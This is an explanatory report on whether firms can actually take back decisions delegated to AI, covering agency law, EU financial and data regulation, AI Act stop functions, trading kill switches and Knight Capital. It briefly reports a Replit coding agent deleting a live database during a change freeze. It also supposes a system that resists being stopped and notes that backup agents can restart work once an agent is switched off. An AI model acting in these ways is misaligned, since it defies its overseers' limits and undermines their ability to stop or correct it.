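# Formal and effective revocability: whether firms can take back decisions delegated to AI

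## What it means to take back a decision given to AI

Firms let AI systems set prices, approve insurance claims and write software, and they usually keep the right to stop using them. Suppose an insurer can cancel the contract for its AI claims system tomorrow without penalty. The forty people who used to assess claims have left or moved to other jobs, and nobody still at the company has decided a claim in three years. The insurer has the right to take back claims decisions, but it has no assessors to make them.

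Economic delegation means letting an AI system make or carry out business decisions that people in the firm used to make. Revocation means ending that delegation. A firm has formal revocability if it has the legal right and the technical means to end the delegation. It has effective revocability if it can end the delegation, do the work another way and survive as a business. The imaginary insurer has only formal revocability. The fallback is whatever does the work after the AI system stops, such as a team of assessors, an older rule-based program or another company's AI.

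### Words without a settled meaning

The literature has no agreed definitions of formal and effective revocability, and writers use similar terms for different things. *Delegation Rights* (2026), which deals with AI agents acting inside a person's online accounts, asks for "effective revocation", meaning that ending an agent's authority also invalidates its login credentials and halts any queued action. Under the definitions above, all of this is formal revocability. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams that mix people and AI agents, requires more. It treats a delegation as reversible if the team can hand the work back to people "without friction or stigma", and it says handing work back has to be routine because organisations under pressure to produce keep delegating more. That comes close to effective revocability for a single team, but it leaves out whether the firm could pay for the change.

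Revocation is an older term in the common law of agency, where it means that a principal (the person on whose behalf someone acts) ends an agent's authority. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) builds a scheme of legal and technical revocation on that idea. It also cites the legal scholar Noam Kolt's observation that ending an AI agent's work may be costly or impractical where stopping it would cause large economic losses. The closest match to the distinction between formal and effective revocability is in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026), which asks whether delegation stays "reversible in practice" or whether people keep only "a nominal right to withdraw it". Sienicki and Sienicki write that an organisation can retain legal authority and physical access and still find it hard to intervene because it has no workable alternative. They offer this as a conceptual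 point, without data on firms, and add that independent fallbacks, retained expertise and tested procedures can prevent it.

Bank supervisors reached a similar view from their experience of outsourcing, that a right to terminate is not enough. Under the European Banking Authority's 2019 guidelines, whose text appears in Better Regulation's *Exit strategies* (2019), banks should keep a documented exit strategy for any critical function they outsource, and plan for the provider's failure or a decline in quality as well as for termination.

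As *Metis AI* (2026) recounts, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that when a decision is irreversible and its consequences are uncertain, keeping the ability to act differently once more is known has a positive "quasi-option value". Suppose, using invented figures, that there is a one-in-ten chance that the insurer's AI system turns out within a year to be badly wrong about some class of claims. The insurer would lose £4 million if it still employed its assessors and could switch back, but £30 million if it didn't. Keeping the team is then worth a tenth of the £26 million difference, or £2.6 million, which a firm will overlook if it counts only the salaries it saves by letting the team go.

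### Formal and real authority

The earliest source of the distinction is the economics of organisations. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, separate the right to decide (formal authority) from effective control over decisions (real authority). Shareholders have formal authority over a board that they barely control, and top executives often simply approve what the divisions propose. This is because a superior can always reverse a subordinate's decision but will hold back if the subordinate knows much more and wants roughly the same things.

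Their model has a principal, who holds formal authority, and an agent, who looks for projects. Before anyone investigates, the projects look identical, and at least one is bad enough that an ignorant person would sooner do nothing than pick at random. The principal finds out what each project is worth with probability E, and pays more in effort the higher she wants E to be. The agent finds out with probability e. The principal's favourite project would earn her B. The agent's favourite earns her, on average, only a fraction α of that, where α (the congruence parameter) measures how far their interests agree. Her expected payoff is

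E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − the cost of her effort.

The first term covers the case where she is informed and chooses for herself. The second covers the case where only the agent is informed. She then approves whatever he proposes, because even the option he likes best is better for her than doing nothing. If neither is informed, they do nothing.

With illustrative values of B = 100, E = 0.2, e = 0.9 and α = 0.8, the principal makes the choice herself in 20 per cent of cases and approves the agent's proposal in 72 per cent. Before the cost of effort, she earns 20 from her own choices and 57.6 from his. She holds all the formal authority, but the agent holds most of the real authority. If she dismissed him and knew no more than before, she would earn only the 20 from her own choices.

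The same formula shows how this can reinforce itself. One more unit of E is worth (1 − α·e)·B to the principal, which is 28 with the numbers above. With a better agent, for whom e = 0.99 and α = 0.95, it is worth only about 6. The better and more trustworthy the agent, the less the principal gains from informing herself, and the less she knows, the more she stands to lose by dismissing him. This can happen without anyone making a mistake. Aghion and Tirole identify other pressures in the same direction, including overload, which leaves a superior little time for each matter, and urgency, which leads to cursory checks. Both are common in a firm that routes thousands of decisions a day through software.

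Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, applies the idea to AI. A system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority even if managers keep the final sign-off. Park also describes "stacked delegation", in which the firm hands its judgement to a system whose limits an outside vendor has set by training, and the firm cannot widen those limits by prompting. A manager who clicks "approve" on every claim may therefore in effect have delegated the decision. For this reason, the definition of economic delegation covers systems that make decisions as well as systems that carry them out, and a human signature is weak evidence that people still decide.

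The model fits AI imperfectly. Much of the paper is about how to encourage the agent, who works harder when he expects to get his way, but software needs no such encouragement. More seriously, a principal in the model who refuses every proposal earns zero at worst. An insurer that stops approving claims does worse than that, because it breaches its policies and loses its customers. E also does not wear away in the model, because the principal chooses how much to find out, whereas a firm that has let its assessors go cannot quickly become well informed again. The last two differences make revocation harder for the firm than the basic model suggests.

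An extension that Aghion and Tirole call contingent delegation comes closer. The agent acts without asking, and the principal can step in afterwards only by paying a cost c. She then overrules him when the stakes exceed c and lets everything else pass, including decisions she knows to be wrong. They compare this to impeaching a president or ousting a management team through a takeover. Effective revocability can be read as depending on the size of c. If reversing a decision costs £10 million, the firm will tolerate any error that costs it less. If reversing it would bankrupt the firm, the right to do so doesn't affect what the firm does.

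### Decision rights on loan

Aghion and Tirole allow that a contract might give an employee an irrevocable right to make some decision. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1999), in *Informal Authority in Organizations*, hold that this is impossible inside a firm because the boss can always overturn a subordinate. Formal authority therefore stays at the top, and the boss can only lend it. The loan rests on a relational contract, an informal promise that both sides keep because the continuing relationship is worth more to them than breaking the promise once.

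Such a promise holds only as long as the boss would lose more than she gained by breaking it. Suppose that overruling a subordinate today would gain her 10, but that he would then stop bringing her good ideas, which are worth 2 a year to her. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, losing 2 a year for ever is equivalent to losing 20 now, so she leaves the decision with him. If his ideas were worth only 0.5 a year, she would lose 5 and would take the decision back.

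Decisions delegated to AI are only on loan, since no law gives software a right to keep them. A boss who takes a decision back from a human subordinate loses some of that person's goodwill, which is a reason not to do it. An AI system has no goodwill to withdraw, so a firm can overrule it as often as it likes without harming the arrangement. The firm is deterred instead by the lack of a fallback, which can develop without anyone having promised anything. Baker and colleagues were concerned with a boss who can take decisions back too easily to make a credible promise to leave them alone. A firm that depends on AI has the opposite problem, because it finds decisions too hard to take back.

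### Four layers

Effective revocability breaks down into four layers, each with its own question:

- Legal right: may we end the delegation?
- Technical switch-off: can we stop the system?
- In-house skill: can we do the work?
- Economic survival: can we afford to?

Formal revocability covers the top two layers. A firm can have one layer without another because each depends on different things. The legal right depends on contracts and regulation, and a lawyer can establish it by reading them. Those documents will not show whether the system has issued credentials to other programs or feeds its output into a dozen more. *Law at the Speed of AI* relays a warning that stopping one agent may also mean stopping each of its sub-agents. A firm that stops everything cleanly still needs claims assessors to take over the work. People can lose skill even if they keep their jobs. *What Human-AI Interaction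 Leaves Behind* (2026) notes that a person may remain formally "in the loop" while the practical capacity to act changes.

The third layer can be measured in two ways. The manual capacity share is the fraction of the present workload that current staff could handle without the AI system. If the insurer receives 1,000 claims a day and its remaining staff could decide 150, the share is 15 per cent. Reversion time is the time from the decision to revoke until the fallback handles the full workload at acceptable quality. A firm can estimate both with a revocation drill, a planned test in which it withdraws the AI system from some of the work and records the results.

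Even a firm that could do all the work by hand might not survive doing so. Its survival horizon is how long it could keep trading after revocation before running out of money. A firm with a survival horizon of four months and a reversion time of nine would run out of money before it finished reverting. Survival also depends on whether competitors revoke too. In unilateral revocation, one firm switches off its AI while its rivals keep theirs, so it must sell at their prices with higher costs. In collective revocation, all the firms in a market switch off together, so costs rise for all of them. An insurer with the same staff and the same contract might pass the fourth layer under collective revocation but fail it under unilateral revocation.

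A firm can also answer yes to a later question on the list and no to an earlier one. For example, a firm with a full team of assessors and ample cash may still have signed a contract with a five-year minimum term.

### Two hospitals

Tran (2026), in *Who Can Change Course?*, describes two hypothetical hospitals that each have one layer of revocability without another. In the first, an oversight committee can order staff to suspend an AI system, but the hospital cannot safely provide the service without it. In the second, switching to another system is technically straightforward, but no responsible body has to consider a well-founded complaint about the current one.

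Each hospital lacks what Tran calls retained option value, the practical scope for changing course after an institution has committed its resources. The alternatives may include modifying the system, moving to another provider or going back to a lower-technology process. Whether each is feasible can be judged only against a stated level of service, budget and period of time. A tested migration, a funded continuity plan and retained expertise are good evidence of retained option value, and stronger evidence than a contractual right to terminate. Keeping options open costs money, as Tran acknowledges, and no institution can remove every dependency.

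The second hospital lacks authoritative corrigibility, the capacity for a substantiated challenge to lead to a decision that can change practice. In AI safety, "corrigibility" usually describes an AI system that accepts correction, but Tran applies the word to institutions. An institution with this capacity has a way to record the evidence, access to someone with authority, a reasoned response that others can review, and the power to act on it. An advisory panel does not provide this capacity if its findings never reach the people who control the contract.

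Tran writes about public bodies and national AI strategies, and the cases are thought experiments, but they apply well enough to firms. The second case shows that a firm could answer yes to all four questions and still never revoke a delegation, because complaints stop at a help desk and nobody's job includes asking whether the delegation should continue. The four layers describe the ability to revoke, while authoritative corrigibility concerns whether anyone is in a position to use that ability. Past behaviour isn't enough to show whether a firm has either. Tran points out that an institution can keep a credible route to correction that it has never needed, and that a deployment may be cancelled only because of a budget cut.

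### Going back, or going elsewhere

Two of the alternatives on Tran's list affect control very differently. Reversion returns the decision to people, with or without simpler software to help them. Substitution replaces one AI system with another, so the decision stays delegated. The European banking guidelines accept either. According to a summary by the law firm Taylor Wessing (2019), exit provisions should aim for an orderly transfer of the service to the bank itself or to another provider. That is reasonable for a supervisor worried about a supplier's collapse, because customers keep their service either way.

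The ability to substitute one AI supplier for another is a poor test of whether a firm could stop delegating. An insurer with three interchangeable suppliers could drop any of them within a week, but it may still need a year to put people back in charge of claims, or be unable to do it at all. Substitution helps when a supplier raises its prices or one model has a fault of its own, but not when all the available models share the fault. It also leaves the firm in Park's stacked delegation, with a different vendor on top. Firms can easily overlook the loss of reversion, the ability to return decisions to people, because each smooth change of supplier seems to show that they can leave. The wider argument that societies could gradually lose control through many such delegations depends mainly on reversion.

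### Stopping and undoing

Revoking a decision delegated to AI prevents the system from making further decisions but does not undo earlier ones. Some of the literature uses "reversibility" for undoing what an AI system has already done. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) defines it as the degree to which the effects of a task can be undone, and contrasts drafting an email with sending one, and flagging a database entry with deleting the database. Revocability and reversibility vary independently. A trading system may be easy to switch off even though nobody can take back its trades. A firm may also be unable to manage without a system that only flags entries for review, although nothing the system does is irreversible.

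Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, studied 695 incidents from two public databases and found the same separation in practice. In July 2025 a coding agent made by Replit deleted a business founder's live database during a freeze on changes. The founder learned of the deletion only after it was complete, too late for an off switch to save the data. Wang and colleagues conclude that what people can stop and what they can undo depend heavily on how much an agent finishes between points of human involvement, which depends on how the agent is deployed as well as on the model. Public databases mostly collect cases that reached the press, so the study shows that such failures happen but not how often.

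For the insurer, stopping the AI system and undoing its decisions both depend on the third layer. If the system has wrongly refused claims for three years, cancelling the contract stops the refusals but doesn't reopen the old files. Someone has to review those files and decide the claims again while also handling the new ones that arrive each day, and the people who knew how to do this have left.

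## The legal right to end the delegation

To take back claims decisions, the insurer must take four legal steps. It must withdraw the AI system's authority to act in the insurer's name, and tell the people who deal with the system. It must end the contract with the supplier. It must recover its data and the records of past decisions, because it cannot answer complaints or reopen old files without them. It must also honour commitments already made through the system, since a customer who accepted a settlement last week can still enforce it.

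### The power to revoke and the right to revoke

Agency law has long covered the legal right to end a delegation to a human agent. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006) sets out the common-law rules in the United States. An agent has actual authority if he reasonably believes, from what the principal has said or done, that she wants him to act. Under section 3.10 she can end that authority by telling him so, "notwithstanding any agreement" between them, even a five-year contract. The revocation takes effect once he has notice of it.

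The contract still determines whether the principal owes damages when a delegation ends. In the California Supreme Court's *Stoll v. Stoll* (1936), a father had persuaded his son to leave his job and manage the family business for $350 a month until the father's estate was settled. Two years later the father was found legally incompetent, which ended the son's authority. The court held that the son could still sue for damages, relying on earlier cases that distinguished the power to revoke from the right to revoke. A principal who has promised not to revoke for a fixed period keeps the power to do so but gives up the right, and owes damages if she revokes.

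Suppose the insurer pays its AI supplier £1.2 million a year under a contract with three years left of its minimum term. The insurer can immediately stop using the system to decide claims, but it will still owe the remaining £3.6 million in fees.

A principal who has told an agent that his authority is over can still be bound by his dealings with outsiders. Under section 3.11, an agent may keep apparent authority after his actual authority ends, for as long as outsiders can reasonably believe, because of something the principal said or did, that he still acts for her. For example, the insurer's system might approve repairs directly with 300 garages. The insurer withdraws the system's authority on Monday, but one copy keeps running, and nobody writes to the garages until Friday. By analogy with these rules, the insurer would probably have to pay for repairs that the garages accepted in good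 faith in the meantime.

Some powers survive even a clear revocation. Section 3.12 describes a "power given as security", which one party grants to protect another's property or to guarantee a debt. For example, a lender might hold the power to sell a borrower's stock if the borrower defaults. Unless the agreement provides otherwise, the borrower cannot revoke that power, although it ends when the debt is repaid. The same would presumably hold if the lender used an AI system to decide when to sell, because the lender would still hold the power. A firm may therefore find decisions it cannot take back in its loan agreements as well as its software contracts.

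### Where the analogy fails

The American Law Institute defines agency as a relationship between two persons who both consent to it. An AI system is not a legal person, so it cannot consent or owe a duty of loyalty, and giving it notice has no legal effect. A human agent has a duty to act only within his actual authority, which gives him a legal reason to stop once he learns of a revocation, but software keeps running until somebody disables its accounts.

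The firm also has less scope to deny responsibility for what its software does. *Law at the Speed of AI* cites a 2024 Canadian case, *Moffatt v Air Canada*, in which the airline unsuccessfully argued that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. A firm that uses a system to deal with customers should expect to be held responsible for what the system tells them, even if it later switches the system off.

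However, the company that supplies the software is a legal person and can be an agent. The same paper cites *Mobley v Workday*, also from 2024, in which a federal court in California considered a claim that a vendor of AI screening software had acted as an employer's agent. The court let the claim proceed but did not decide it. If such claims succeed, the ordinary rules on revocation would apply between the firm and its vendor, though not between the firm and the program.

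### Exit as a duty

Agency law leaves a firm free to make itself dependent. Financial regulation does not leave it quite so free. Article 28 of the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), in the text published by the Council of the European Union (2022), covers financial firms that buy information and communication technology (ICT) services. It has applied since January 2025. Firms must make sure that they can terminate these contracts in any of four situations:

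- the supplier significantly breaches the law or the contract;
- monitoring brings to light circumstances that could alter how the service performs;
- the supplier has shown weaknesses in managing its ICT risks;
- the contract prevents the supervisor from supervising the firm effectively.

None of these helps an insurer that is satisfied with its supplier but wants people to assess claims again. That insurer has to negotiate a wider termination clause.

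For services that support "critical or important functions", Article 28 also requires that the firm be able to leave without disrupting its business, limiting its compliance with regulation or harming the service that clients receive. The firm must identify alternatives, plan how to move the service and the data to another provider or back in-house, and test the plan. This comes close to a duty of effective revocability. But like the older banking guidelines, Article 28 allows substitution, so a firm can comply without planning for reversion. It also covers only outside suppliers, so an insurer that built its own claims model would not need an exit plan under that article, however heavily it relied on the model.

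A supplementary EU regulation, reproduced in Advisera's *CDR 2024-1773 Article 10*, requires the plan to be realistic and feasible, with a schedule that fits the contract's termination terms. If the supplier can leave on 90 days' notice and the insurer needs nine months to rebuild a claims team, for example, the plan leaves the insurer with neither for about six months.

In the UK, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, distinguishes planned exits from "stressed" ones, such as an exit forced by a supplier's insolvency. A new version of its supervisory statement SS2/21, *Outsourcing and third party risk management* (Bank of England, 2026), takes effect on 18 March 2027. Until then, firms follow the 2021 version. According to the consultancy Crowe, the update extends firms' scrutiny beyond material outsourcing to other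 material arrangements with third parties. That could matter for AI, because a firm that licenses a model may not consider that outsourcing.

The PRA has no preferred form of exit. It expects a firm to start planning its exit before signing the contract, to work out the cost, time and skills required, and to set measurable criteria for a successful exit. It also lets firms limit their termination rights to situations such as a material breach or a risk beyond their tolerance, so the UK rules do not guarantee a right to leave at will either.

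One passage in the new statement shows how heavily these rules draw on an older kind of outsourcing. In 2019 the PRA reviewed insurers' plans for the failure of the companies that administered their policies. It found several good practices, including contract terms for transferring the supplier's employees to the insurer. If an insurer has outsourced its claims to people, such terms let it get experienced people back. An AI supplier, however, may employ engineers and salespeople but have no claims assessors to transfer. The PRA also commended insurers for understanding the limits of "step-in rights", which let a customer take over the running of a service. These rights are hard to use when the supplier serves several customers from shared facilities, as many AI suppliers do.

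### Notice, transition and charges under the Data Act

The EU's Data Act, adopted in 2023, reaches well beyond finance. Its chapter on switching has applied since 12 September 2025 to cloud services, including software that customers use over the internet, and it gives them a right to move to another provider or to their own equipment. The main time limits, as adopted, are these:

| Stage | Limit |
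|---|---|
| Notice that the customer must give | At most two months |
| Transition, with the service still running | At most 30 days, or up to seven months if the provider shows that 30 days is technically unfeasible |
| Retrieving data after the transition | At least 30 days |
| Switching charges | No more than the provider's direct costs until 12 January 2027, and none from that date |

The customer can also extend the transition once. An insurer could leave its contract in about three months in the ordinary case and about nine in the slow case. The ban on switching charges does not cover penalties for ending a fixed-term contract early, so the £3.6 million in the earlier example might still be payable. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed lighter rules for some older contracts, chiefly those for custom-made services or with smaller providers. A firm with a contract signed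 on or before 12 September 2025 should therefore check which rules apply.

The Act helps most with the third of the insurer's four steps, recovering data. The customer can retrieve the data it put in and the data its use of the service generated, but not the provider's trade secrets, which will usually include the model. The insurer would leave with three years of claims and decisions. If the system had not been set up to record why it refused a claim, the insurer could not use this right to obtain the reasons.

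### Two proposals from 2026

*Law at the Speed of AI* (November 2026) proposes a credential system in which revoking an agent's authority also revokes that of its sub-agents. Each agent's credential would derive from an entry in a public register, and each sub-agent's from the credential of the agent above it, so revoking the top credential would invalidate all those below it. The system would notify the software that checks credentials at each business the agents deal with, and that software would then reject the revoked credentials. The system would also record when the authority ended and when the agent stopped, so that the firm could measure the gap between the two.

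A business that has not received the message can go on relying on a credential until it expires, so the expiry time caps the firm's exposure. If an agent places 50 orders an hour worth £200 each, a credential that lasts 12 hours exposes the firm to £120,000 of unwanted orders with such a business, while one that lasts 15 minutes exposes it to £2,500. This is an improvement on writing to 300 garages, but the proposal works only among businesses that have joined the scheme. Its detailed technical standards have still to be written, and whether an entry in the register counts as notice to everybody else would depend on new legislation.

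If ending an agent's work altogether would cause significant loss, the proposal also provides for narrowing the agent's authority instead of revoking it. This is sensible, but it means that the firms most dependent on an agent would be the least likely to revoke its authority completely.

*Delegation Rights* examines a different obstacle, the online platform on which an agent works. A firm that buys supplies through a marketplace may want its own AI agent to use its account, and the marketplace may refuse. Zhang and Xu propose a "delegation right", under which an account holder could authorise an automated proxy to do what she may already do by hand, and could withdraw that permission at any time. They compare three regimes in a bargaining model. If the platform has a veto, users and agent companies invest too little, because the platform can shut them out or demand a share once they have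 spent the money. If users have an unconditional right, agent companies spend too little on safety, because other people bear part of the harm. Zhang and Xu favour a third regime, in which the platform must admit agents that meet a certified standard, including revocability, and may refuse the rest. Their simulations use illustrative values rather than estimates from any actual dispute.

Such a right would make substitution easier, because a firm could dismiss one agent and appoint another without asking the platform. Reversion never required the platform's permission, since the account holder can always log in and do the work by hand if she has the staff.

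### What a perfect right would leave unsolved

Suppose both proposals became law and worked perfectly, and the insurer could leave its contract at any time without charge. When it revoked the system's authority, all the system's credentials would stop working immediately, every garage would know, and the records would arrive in good order. The remaining staff would still fall 850 claims further behind each working day, with 17,000 waiting after 20 days.

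A regulator could fine the insurer for the delay, but the insurer would still lack assessors. The right to end the contract would also have given the insurer little leverage beforehand, because a supplier that knows its customer cannot manage without it has little to fear from a termination clause when they negotiate the next price. This is the hold-up problem in Zhang and Xu's model, with the supplier in the platform's place.

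The legal right still matters. A firm with a full claims team and a five-year minimum term needs only a shorter contract to be able to take its decisions back. Notice periods and charges also determine whether a firm can run a revocation drill on a tenth of its claims, which is the cheapest way to learn about the other layers.

### Measuring the legal layer

Four figures describe most of a firm's legal position, and a lawyer and an accountant could produce them from the firm's existing documents.

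The notice required from the firm and the notice required from the supplier both need recording, because the first sets the earliest date on which the firm can stop paying and the second sets how long it has to prepare a fallback. The supplier's notice period is the one to compare with reversion time. Neither notice period binds a government, as customers of two Claude models found in June 2026.

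Exit charges should include everything the firm would owe for leaving: penalties, unused minimum fees and the cost of moving data. Dividing the total by monthly profit gives a figure that managers can compare across contracts. A charge of £3.6 million is 18 months' profit for a firm that earns £200,000 a month and less than a week's for one that earns £20 million.

Commitments that outlast termination are hard to value, and firms can easily forget them. If an AI pricing system has sold 20,000 one-year policies at £50 below cost each, the firm will still lose £1 million after switching it off. The firm's estimate should also include orders that outsiders could accept in good faith before they hear of the revocation.

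The last measure is the share of contracts with a tested exit plan. For financial firms, the denominator can come from the register of ICT contracts required by Article 28 of DORA, which marks those supporting critical or important functions. The numerator depends on what counts as a test. A firm with 40 such contracts might have written plans for 30, tried out part of the plan for 12, and used its fallback to do the actual work for only two. It could report 75, 30 or 5 per cent, but only the last figure is a useful measure of effective revocability.

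The new UK statement is consistent with all of these readings. It asks firms to test stressed exit plans "as far as possible", and gives the example of a firm that backs up its cloud data and mainly tests whether the backup matches the original. The insurer could pass that test every year without any person deciding a claim.

A written plan that nobody has tested is weaker still, partly because of when firms write it. The Bank of England wants them to begin before they sign the contract, which is good practice because they can still choose another supplier or insist on better terms. But the people who used to do the work are also still there at that point. For the insurer, a plan to hand claims back to its forty assessors would have been realistic on the day it signed. Periodic reviews are supposed to catch the loss of those staff, but a reviewer who only checks the plan against the contract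 will miss it.

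## Switching the system off

A firm with the legal right to end a delegation still has to stop the software. For a chatbot on a website, that may take one click. The insurer's claims system is harder to stop because it now approves repairs with garages, pays customers, answers letters and supplies the figures the finance department uses to estimate what the insurer owes. The insurer has to stop all of this without paying a customer twice or leaving a car half-repaired.

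### The steps of a clean stop

In a planned shutdown, the insurer's staff would work through six steps:

1. Find every place where the system acts: each account it can log in to, each program that uses its output and each running copy.
2. Halt new actions, so that the system takes on no more claims.
3. Settle half-finished transactions, such as a repair that the system has approved but not paid for.
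4. Withdraw the system's credentials, meaning the passwords and digital keys that let it into other software.
5. Reach a safe state, in which nothing harmful happens while nobody is deciding.
6. Route incoming work to the fallback.

In an emergency, the firm withdraws the system's credentials first. This stops the damage sooner but also interrupts transactions, so a payment may go out without being recorded on the claim.

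The safe state depends on what the system does. If a bank switches off the software that screens card payments for fraud, it can let every payment through or block them all. Either choice hurts somebody, and the bank should decide which to use before an emergency.

### How the steps fail

To find the places where the system acts, a firm usually starts from documents, which show the connections that people planned. The documents may omit a spreadsheet that a finance analyst linked to the system's daily cost estimates two years ago without telling anyone.

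Other software may also keep running when the system stops. A payment program that receives no answer might wait, treat the silence as a refusal or reuse the last answer it had. An online shop that switches off its pricing system may keep selling at the last prices the system set, so the firm still acts on the system's decisions.

The search is harder still when AI agents start other agents. Tomašev and colleagues describe a chain where agent A delegates to B, which passes part of the task to C. A may have no contract with C, and B may not want to reveal its supplier, so whoever runs A cannot list everything that has to stop. They propose that each agent pass on only the permissions a sub-task needs. They would also cancel credentials along the whole chain, as would *Law at the Speed of AI*, and suspicious behaviour could trigger this automatically.

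They also want such chains to survive failures. A contract could name a backup agent that takes over automatically when the original agent misses a checkpoint. This helps a firm that wants the task done, but a firm trying to return the work to people would have to disable the clause first. Otherwise, switching off one agent would start another.

People are most needed to deal with half-finished work when its effects can't be undone. Tomašev and colleagues propose letting software reassign a failed task if its effects are reversible, but ending a critical, irreversible task immediately or referring it to a person. The insurer has few people left to handle those referrals.

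A firm may need its supplier to switch a system off. If the claims system runs on the supplier's computers, the insurer can block the system from the insurer's own network, but an agent with logins for the garages' booking sites could keep using them until the supplier or the garages act. For trading firms, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's financial markets regulator, gives non-binding guidance in its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), which calls for outsourcing contracts that let the firm suspend or terminate algorithmic trading without the supplier's consent or help. A supplier or a government can also switch off a system that the firm wants to keep, as happened in 2026.

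A system that resisted being stopped would defeat this layer altogether.

### Stopping, rolling back and replacing

Stopping a system means it takes no further action. Rolling back means reinstalling an earlier version of the software, and replacing means giving the work to another system or to people. Rolling back is tempting in an emergency because it keeps the service running, but it helps only if the earlier version still works and the new one caused the fault. It also doesn't undo what the newer version has done. A firm that rolls back to last month's AI model hasn't taken the decision back, because an AI model still makes it.

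### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, lost more than $460 million because its staff took about 45 minutes to stop a trading program. The program was conventional software, not AI, but the failure involved nearly every step of a shutdown. The fullest public account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a US Securities and Exchange Commission order that Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

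The program, called SMARS, received customers' orders, split them where necessary and sent them to exchanges. It still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. Power Peg originally counted the shares it bought or sold so that it would stop when it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counting function elsewhere in the program and did not retest Power Peg.

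In late July 2012 Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors. It reused a flag (a yes-or-no setting) that had once activated Power Peg. A technician failed to install the code on one of the eight servers, and nobody checked. When trading began on 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag activated Power Peg, which kept sending orders because its mechanism for stopping no longer worked.

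From 212 customer orders, SMARS made 4 million trades in 154 stocks, an average of nearly 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it had not meant to sell. Its staff looked for the fault while the system went on trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, rolling them back to a version that still contained Power Peg, so new orders activated it there as well.

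The SEC found that Knight lacked several controls:

- a check that compared the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it;
- a limit on the firm's total exposure that would block further orders automatically;
- a written procedure for installing code on SMARS, with a second person to check the work;
- a rule for retesting unused code after changing it;
- guidance for staff on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

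Knight had a monitoring screen, and senior staff saw the positions building up on it when the market opened. But the screen gave no alerts, did not display account limits and lagged when trading was heavy. The account where the unwanted positions appeared had a $2 million limit, but nothing enforced it. Before the market opened, Knight's systems had sent staff 97 e-mails mentioning Power Peg, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff generally did not read such messages.

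Knight was entitled to stop trading at any moment, and no supplier prevented it from doing so. But it did not know exactly what was on its servers, and it had no rule for when to disconnect first and investigate afterwards. Disconnecting SMARS would have cost Knight money, since the router normally accounted for about one per cent or more of all trading in listed US shares. The loss averaged about $10 million a minute over the 45 minutes. Knight later paid a further $12 million to settle the charges, according to the SEC (2013).

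### The stop function in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires a stop function for "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current wording. Under paragraph 4(e), the provider must supply the system so that the people assigned to oversee it can intervene in its operation, or interrupt it through "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that halts it in a safe state. Under paragraph 4(d), they must also be able to decide not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output.

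Both duties apply "as appropriate and proportionate". The provider can build the measures into the system, specify measures for the customer to carry out, or do both. The article does not require the customer to have anyone ready to do the work after switching the system off.

The requirement will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. An amendment published in July 2026 postponed the Annex III date from 2 August 2026, the National Law Review reports.

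Even then, Article 14 will not cover many business decisions. The list of high-risk uses, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III*, includes recruitment, credit scoring, and risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance, but not insurance claims. The European Commission's *Essential Services* confirms that software for managing health insurance claims is outside the insurance category. The insurer could run its claims system in 2028 without a stop button and still comply with Article 14. A retailer whose AI sets shop prices, or a software company whose AI writes code, could generally do the same.

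### The kill functionality for trading algorithms

Investment firms that trade by algorithm face a more demanding rule under MiFID II, the EU's main law on financial markets. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016), known as RTS 6, sets out the details. Article 12 requires "kill functionality", which means that in an emergency the firm must be able to cancel immediately any or all of its unexecuted orders at any trading venue. The firm must also be able to identify the algorithm and the trader, desk or client behind each order, which lets it cancel one faulty algorithm's orders and leave the rest.

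ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017) allows a firm's kill function to be a mixture of switches and procedures rather than a single button or piece of software, provided that one decision by the firm can withdraw all its orders, or any subset of them, at once. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584*, trading venues must also have a kill function that can cancel a member's orders at the member's request if the member is technically unable to do so itself.

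Cancelling orders does not undo completed trades or stop a running algorithm from sending new orders. Other articles of RTS 6 (European Commission, 2016) address these gaps. Firms must have arrangements for shutting an algorithm down without causing disorderly trading, and for managing the orders and positions it leaves behind. They must review and test these arrangements every year. A trading system must also switch off automatically after a set number of repeated executions, and stay off until a designated member of staff turns it on again.

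Knight needed the automatic cut-off most, because millions of its orders had already become trades. RTS 6 also requires monitoring systems to raise an alert within five seconds of an unexpected event. At Knight's average rate, SMARS would have made about 7,400 trades in that time.

These rules apply whether or not the algorithm uses AI. The AI Act's stop function requirement does not currently apply to trading because, as ESMA notes, the Act does not class AI-based algorithmic trading as high-risk. Trading is also unusually easy to stop. A firm that trades with its own money can close its positions, at some cost, and stop trading, whereas the insurer will keep receiving claims as its customers have accidents.

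### Measuring the technical layer

A firm can learn most of what it needs to know about its technical ability to stop a system from four measures. The invented results below are for a test in which the insurer stops its whole claims system.

| Measure | What to record | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Time to halt | From the decision to the last action by any copy or sub-agent | 8 seconds |
| Unfinished transactions | Claims in progress at the moment of the halt | 3,000 |
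| Dependencies found before the test | Those listed beforehand, as a share of all those known afterwards | 24 of 30, or 80% |
| Time until the fallback receives work | From the halt until the first claim reaches an assessor with its file | 2 hours |

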